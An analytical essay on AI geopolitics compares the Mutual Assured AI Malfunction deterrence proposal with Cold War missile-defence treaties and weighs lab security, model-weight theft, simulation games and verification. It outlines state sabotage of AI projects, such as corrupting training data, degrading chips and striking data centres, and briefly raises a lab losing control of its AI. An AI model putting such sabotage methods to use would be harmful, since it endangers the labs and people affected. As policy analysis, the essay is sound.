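The Soviet Union put 64 interceptors around Moscow. The United States began fitting three warheads to each of its newest land-based missiles, partly to overwhelm such defences, and eventually deployed 550 of these missiles. That added 1,100 warheads, about 17 for every interceptor. If the interceptors had caused the whole increase, the offset would have been far above 100%. However, American planners also wanted more warheads to cover more targets, so some of the increase would have come anyway.

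In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, which a later protocol cut to one site. It also banned each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance, or deliberately hiding things from them. So the treaty kept both countries vulnerable and let each see that the other was. The United States withdrew in 2002. In 2018 President Putin unveiled several new Russian weapons designed to get past missile defences and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal.

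A similar treaty on lab security would be much harder to enforce. Missile defences need enormous radars that take years to build and are visible from space. A lab's defences are mostly software, rules and locked doors, so satellites could not confirm that a country had kept them weak enough to comply.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use the treaty as a model for AI. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect it to come from fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. A lab might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times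 as fast as a person. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, the lab would do a decade's work in a year.

At that speed a small lead could become very large. A lab that started three months before its rival would make as much progress before the rival began as used to take 30 months. A country that far ahead might develop weapons no other country could resist, or lose control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that either outcome would threaten the survival of other states, so those states would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war, and they think it already exists.

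The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on the rival's project. It might then corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which could pass for bad luck because training runs are unpredictable. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power or cooling systems, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think defending against all this is impractical. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also reach it during construction.

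None of this works unless rivals can see each other's projects. A government that can't tell whether a data centre is automating AI research or running chatbots may strike the wrong target or act too late. A project's leaders won't hold back if they expect nobody to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to make clear what would provoke them, to avoid fortifying their data centres and to accept inspections. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft fly over to check for hidden military deployments.

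### Why the proposal stops short of superpower-proof security

Hendrycks and colleagues still want labs to be secure enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might publish the weights because they believe everyone should have them. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. They consider publication worse than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can recall published weights and terrorists are far more likely than governments to use a model to build biological weapons.

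Hendrycks and colleagues call security against superpowers implausible. Attempting it would take years of extreme effort. Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site. They think these measures would still fail to keep a superpower out and would make sabotage more likely.

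The drawbacks are real whether or not the rest of the theory is right. But a lab could aim for SL4, which would prevent a great deal of routine theft. The rival could still use one of its few top-priority operations to learn about the project that frightened it most.

A lab also can't weaken its security against only one rival. If Chinese intelligence can get in easily, Russian and North Korean hackers probably can too. A spy who gets in to check on a lab's progress can usually steal something as well. Hendrycks and colleagues count the theft of model weights as covert sabotage, and a defender of their proposal has argued that it qualifies because it narrows the leader's advantage. But even if the theft calms the rival, the lab no longer has sole control of its best model.

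### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Everyone knows what a nuclear attack looks like, so nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI has no such line, because a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, makes a related point in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A model trained to program well may also be good at AI research, and even its developers can't reliably predict how good. MIRI also thinks that drawing the line at fully automated research would be dangerously late.

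Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections automated research takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point, but everyone would notice a collapsed power grid. If AI gradually takes over more of a lab's research, there may be no single day when rivals can agree that the lab has gone too far.

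Poor visibility into rivals' progress makes the security dilemma worse. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that chips and data centres are an incomplete guide to that progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because better algorithms had let the company use less computing power. Governments could miss a breakthrough or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for dominance. Arnold also thinks little separates spying to monitor a rival from stealing its secrets to overtake it.

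MIRI also points out that the argument is circular. The threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state can't make a precise threat until it has learned from inspections what its rivals are doing. MIRI thinks the state would instead have to make a broader threat, such as one against targets unrelated to dangerous AI.

It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. A lab whose training run goes wrong can restart from an earlier saved version. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply, that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as if the sabotage had succeeded.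 If the sabotage has an 80% chance of working, carrying on still gives the state a 20% chance of success. So the threat deters only if the attack would also do other harm, and threats of wider harm are the most likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a project, because the other side has to spend money and time on defences. They add that a state which hardens its project while refusing to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions, and that rivals could then justifiably consider stronger action. This test is risky because labs also harden their systems against criminals and terrorists, and the two motives may look much the same from outside.

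MAIM's defenders make a better case when they argue that many of these dangers come from the AI race itself. Governments would spy on one another and fear sudden breakthroughs even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Clear warnings and inspections might reduce those dangers, and states could adopt both without accepting the rest of the proposal.

### What the Cold War superpowers chose to protect

The ABM comparison leaves out that the superpowers protected their missiles, burying some in concrete silos and hiding others in submarines, even as they left their cities exposed. Protecting these weapons made both sides safer, because neither could hope to destroy all of the other's in a surprise attack. Mazarr concludes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. MAIM depends on keeping an attack possible, whereas nuclear peace depended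 on making a first strike pointless.

Mazarr of RAND wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would also protect those projects by hardening, hiding and spreading out their parts. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making American AI more resilient so that rivals have less reason to attack it.

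The disagreement depends on whether a leading AI project is more like a missile silo or a missile defence system. Protecting the project would pose little threat to rivals if they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons whatever it produced. But if it could produce a way to disarm them, protecting it would push them to build more weapons, as McNamara feared missile interceptors would. Hendrycks and colleagues take this second possibility seriously because superintelligent AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers.

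In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, the political scientist James Fearon makes a strong argument on the other side. He writes that no state could realistically test a plan to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, and that the rival could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. That makes a reliable disarming strike very unlikely. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that leaders' beliefs may matter more, because a government might attack to stop a rival from building a weapon that would never have worked.

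Mueller acknowledges that a country can't both maximize its protection and reassure its rivals by staying vulnerable. But he notes that most measures to protect AI give a state little power to attack anyone, so rivals have less to fear from them than from new weapons. He also doubts that the United States could make its AI vulnerable enough to reassure China, since the industry is large and spread across many private companies.

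Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would know less about the other, and the promises not to attack would be harder to trust. Hardening and spreading out the projects would avoid this problem, because rivals could still observe them without being able to destroy them completely.

### Would a project closed to spies invite an attack?

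Katzke and Futerman argue that a country racing to build superintelligence loses whether or not its security works. Rivals copy the work and keep up if their spies can get in, and may attack to stop the project if they can't. The country could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could hide its progress, or if the rivals thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman think complete secrecy is unlikely because data centres are so big, and they consider a race very dangerous when it is close enough to give both sides hope of winning.

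Mueller suggests that tighter security at American AI labs might make an attack on them more tempting. Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to use faster. They would then want to spy on the labs rather than attack them, but good security would prevent the spying.

But China would still have many alternatives to war. It could spend more on its own research, try harder to recruit insiders or distil whatever models American companies still sold. It would also face a nuclear-armed opponent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more dangerous. China also turns away American chips to protect its own industry, so it does not seem close to risking war over AI.

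Past preventive attacks, whether considered or carried out, don't suggest that secrecy was the main cause either. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. American officials could follow the programme in satellite photographs, and its progress was part of what worried them. They decided against an attack. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but the reactor was no secret and Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

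The trap therefore becomes a danger later, if one country seems about to gain an overwhelming advantage and its rival has run out of other ways to respond. Even a small risk of that would matter a great deal, because a war between nuclear powers would do far more harm than model theft. The offset doesn't include that harm, since it measures only months of progress.

### What players do in simulated AI races

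Nobody has observed a race to superintelligence, but people have simulated one in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports the impressions of three people who ran 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games, and it didn't generally calm the players. When one side was ahead in AI and the other in hacking, a theft near the end of a game could suddenly change the race, and it often made the situation less stable. This is evidence against relying on theft to keep rivals content.

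In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its project. In the example that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give, the attackers had learned about that project from published research or by hacking. So seeing a rival's progress can also set off an attack. But open military build-ups could be less destabilising than the secret growth of hacking power, which supports the case for visibility.

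These games are better evidence of what could happen than of how likely it is. Players compete to win within a few hours, dice decide many outcomes, and nobody risks a real war. The organisers also filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory. Still, MIRI reports a similar pattern from other exercises, in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing them but not stopping them.

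### Do secure weights make the race more attractive?

In *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan asks whether better security at AI labs could make things worse. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by paying to train one. If theft were impossible, the first country or company to build an extremely capable AI could dominate everyone else, so countries and companies would have a huge incentive to race. Jordan concludes that each improvement in security makes investment somewhat more attractive.

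Suppose a model is worth 100 to its developer if nobody else has it, and 40 if a rival steals a copy. With a 60% chance of theft, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 40 = 64. If security cuts the chance to 20%, the value rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. The developer can now justify spending over a third more on the model.

Jordan objects that governments could probably steal the leading models already, yet investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI. One likely explanation is that theft by a foreign government costs a company much less than the example assumes. A Chinese agency that stole an OpenAI model couldn't easily sell it to OpenAI's customers, and it would need many chips to run it at scale. If theft cut the model's value only from 100 to 90, better security would raise the expected value from 94 to 98, or about 4%.

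The argument applies better to governments. A state that wants a model for military advantage loses most of that advantage when a rival gets the same model. Officials might therefore be much more willing to fund a national AI project if they believed it would stay secret.

But theft can also speed up a race, because it narrows the lead. Suppose a lab is ten months ahead and needs six months to test whether its new model is safe to use for AI research. It can finish the tests and still be four months ahead. If a rival steals the weights, the lead almost disappears, and the lab may skip the tests. The rival may also start using the model without help from the people who know its faults.

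Good security doesn't guarantee that a lab will use its lead this way. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, no team ever delayed its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, though the organisers nearly always offered the choice. Security can give a cautious lab time for testing, but it also makes winning more valuable to a reckless lab.

Visibility may also have a drawback here. *Racing to the precipice*, a mathematical model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, found that competing teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to skip safety precautions. The model is very simple, but its result is a reason not to assume that more information always makes rivals calmer.

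On balance, Jordan's argument is a weak reason to leave model weights unprotected. Companies are already investing heavily despite the risk of theft, and a stolen model could erase a lead almost immediately.

### Verification as a substitute for spying

If rivals need to know about each other's AI projects, they could use inspections instead of leaving their labs open to theft. For example, inspectors might confirm that a data centre isn't running fully automated AI research and learn nothing about how its models work.

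Arms control has often failed because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance tend to reveal military secrets too, according to research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this research, are hopeful about verifying an agreement on superintelligence. Building it would probably require the very largest data centres, which satellites can spot, and countries could keep their military AI in other buildings, out of the inspectors' sight.

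Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that civilian and military AI are almost indistinguishable, and that inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Current practice supports their argument, because companies use the same huge data centres to develop commercial models and the systems that might one day automate AI research. Satellites can therefore show where the computers are but not what they are being used for.

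Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI as the inspector, an idea they call speculative. The AI would examine the code inside the data centre and report only whether the project followed the rules. This might prevent the leaks that are possible with a human inspector, who would remember any secrets they saw. Both governments would have to trust the inspector's software and the machine it ran on, and either side might tamper with them.

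MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could count chips without reading any code. But such limits would also delay useful AI.

Inspections and good security support each other. A lab that controls everything leaving its network can let inspectors in without giving them a chance to steal. Protecting the weights would also make an agreement more reliable, since a limit on training new models does little to restrain a country that can steal one. For now, the most sensible course is to protect the weights as well as possible while leaving the data centres visible and negotiating over inspections.

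Verification may not have to be perfect. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between restraint and racing as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. Restraint is the better choice when

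10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even weak evidence that the rival is keeping its word would be enough.

That result depends on racing alone being a poor choice. If racing alone is worth 9 points instead of 2, each country must be more than 50% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. If it is worth 11, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so inspections would have to come with penalties for cheating. Katzke and Futerman think a lone racer would do badly because it would risk war, losing control of its AI and a dangerous concentration of power at home. Some American officials evidently think winning is worth more than that. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop highly advanced AI first.
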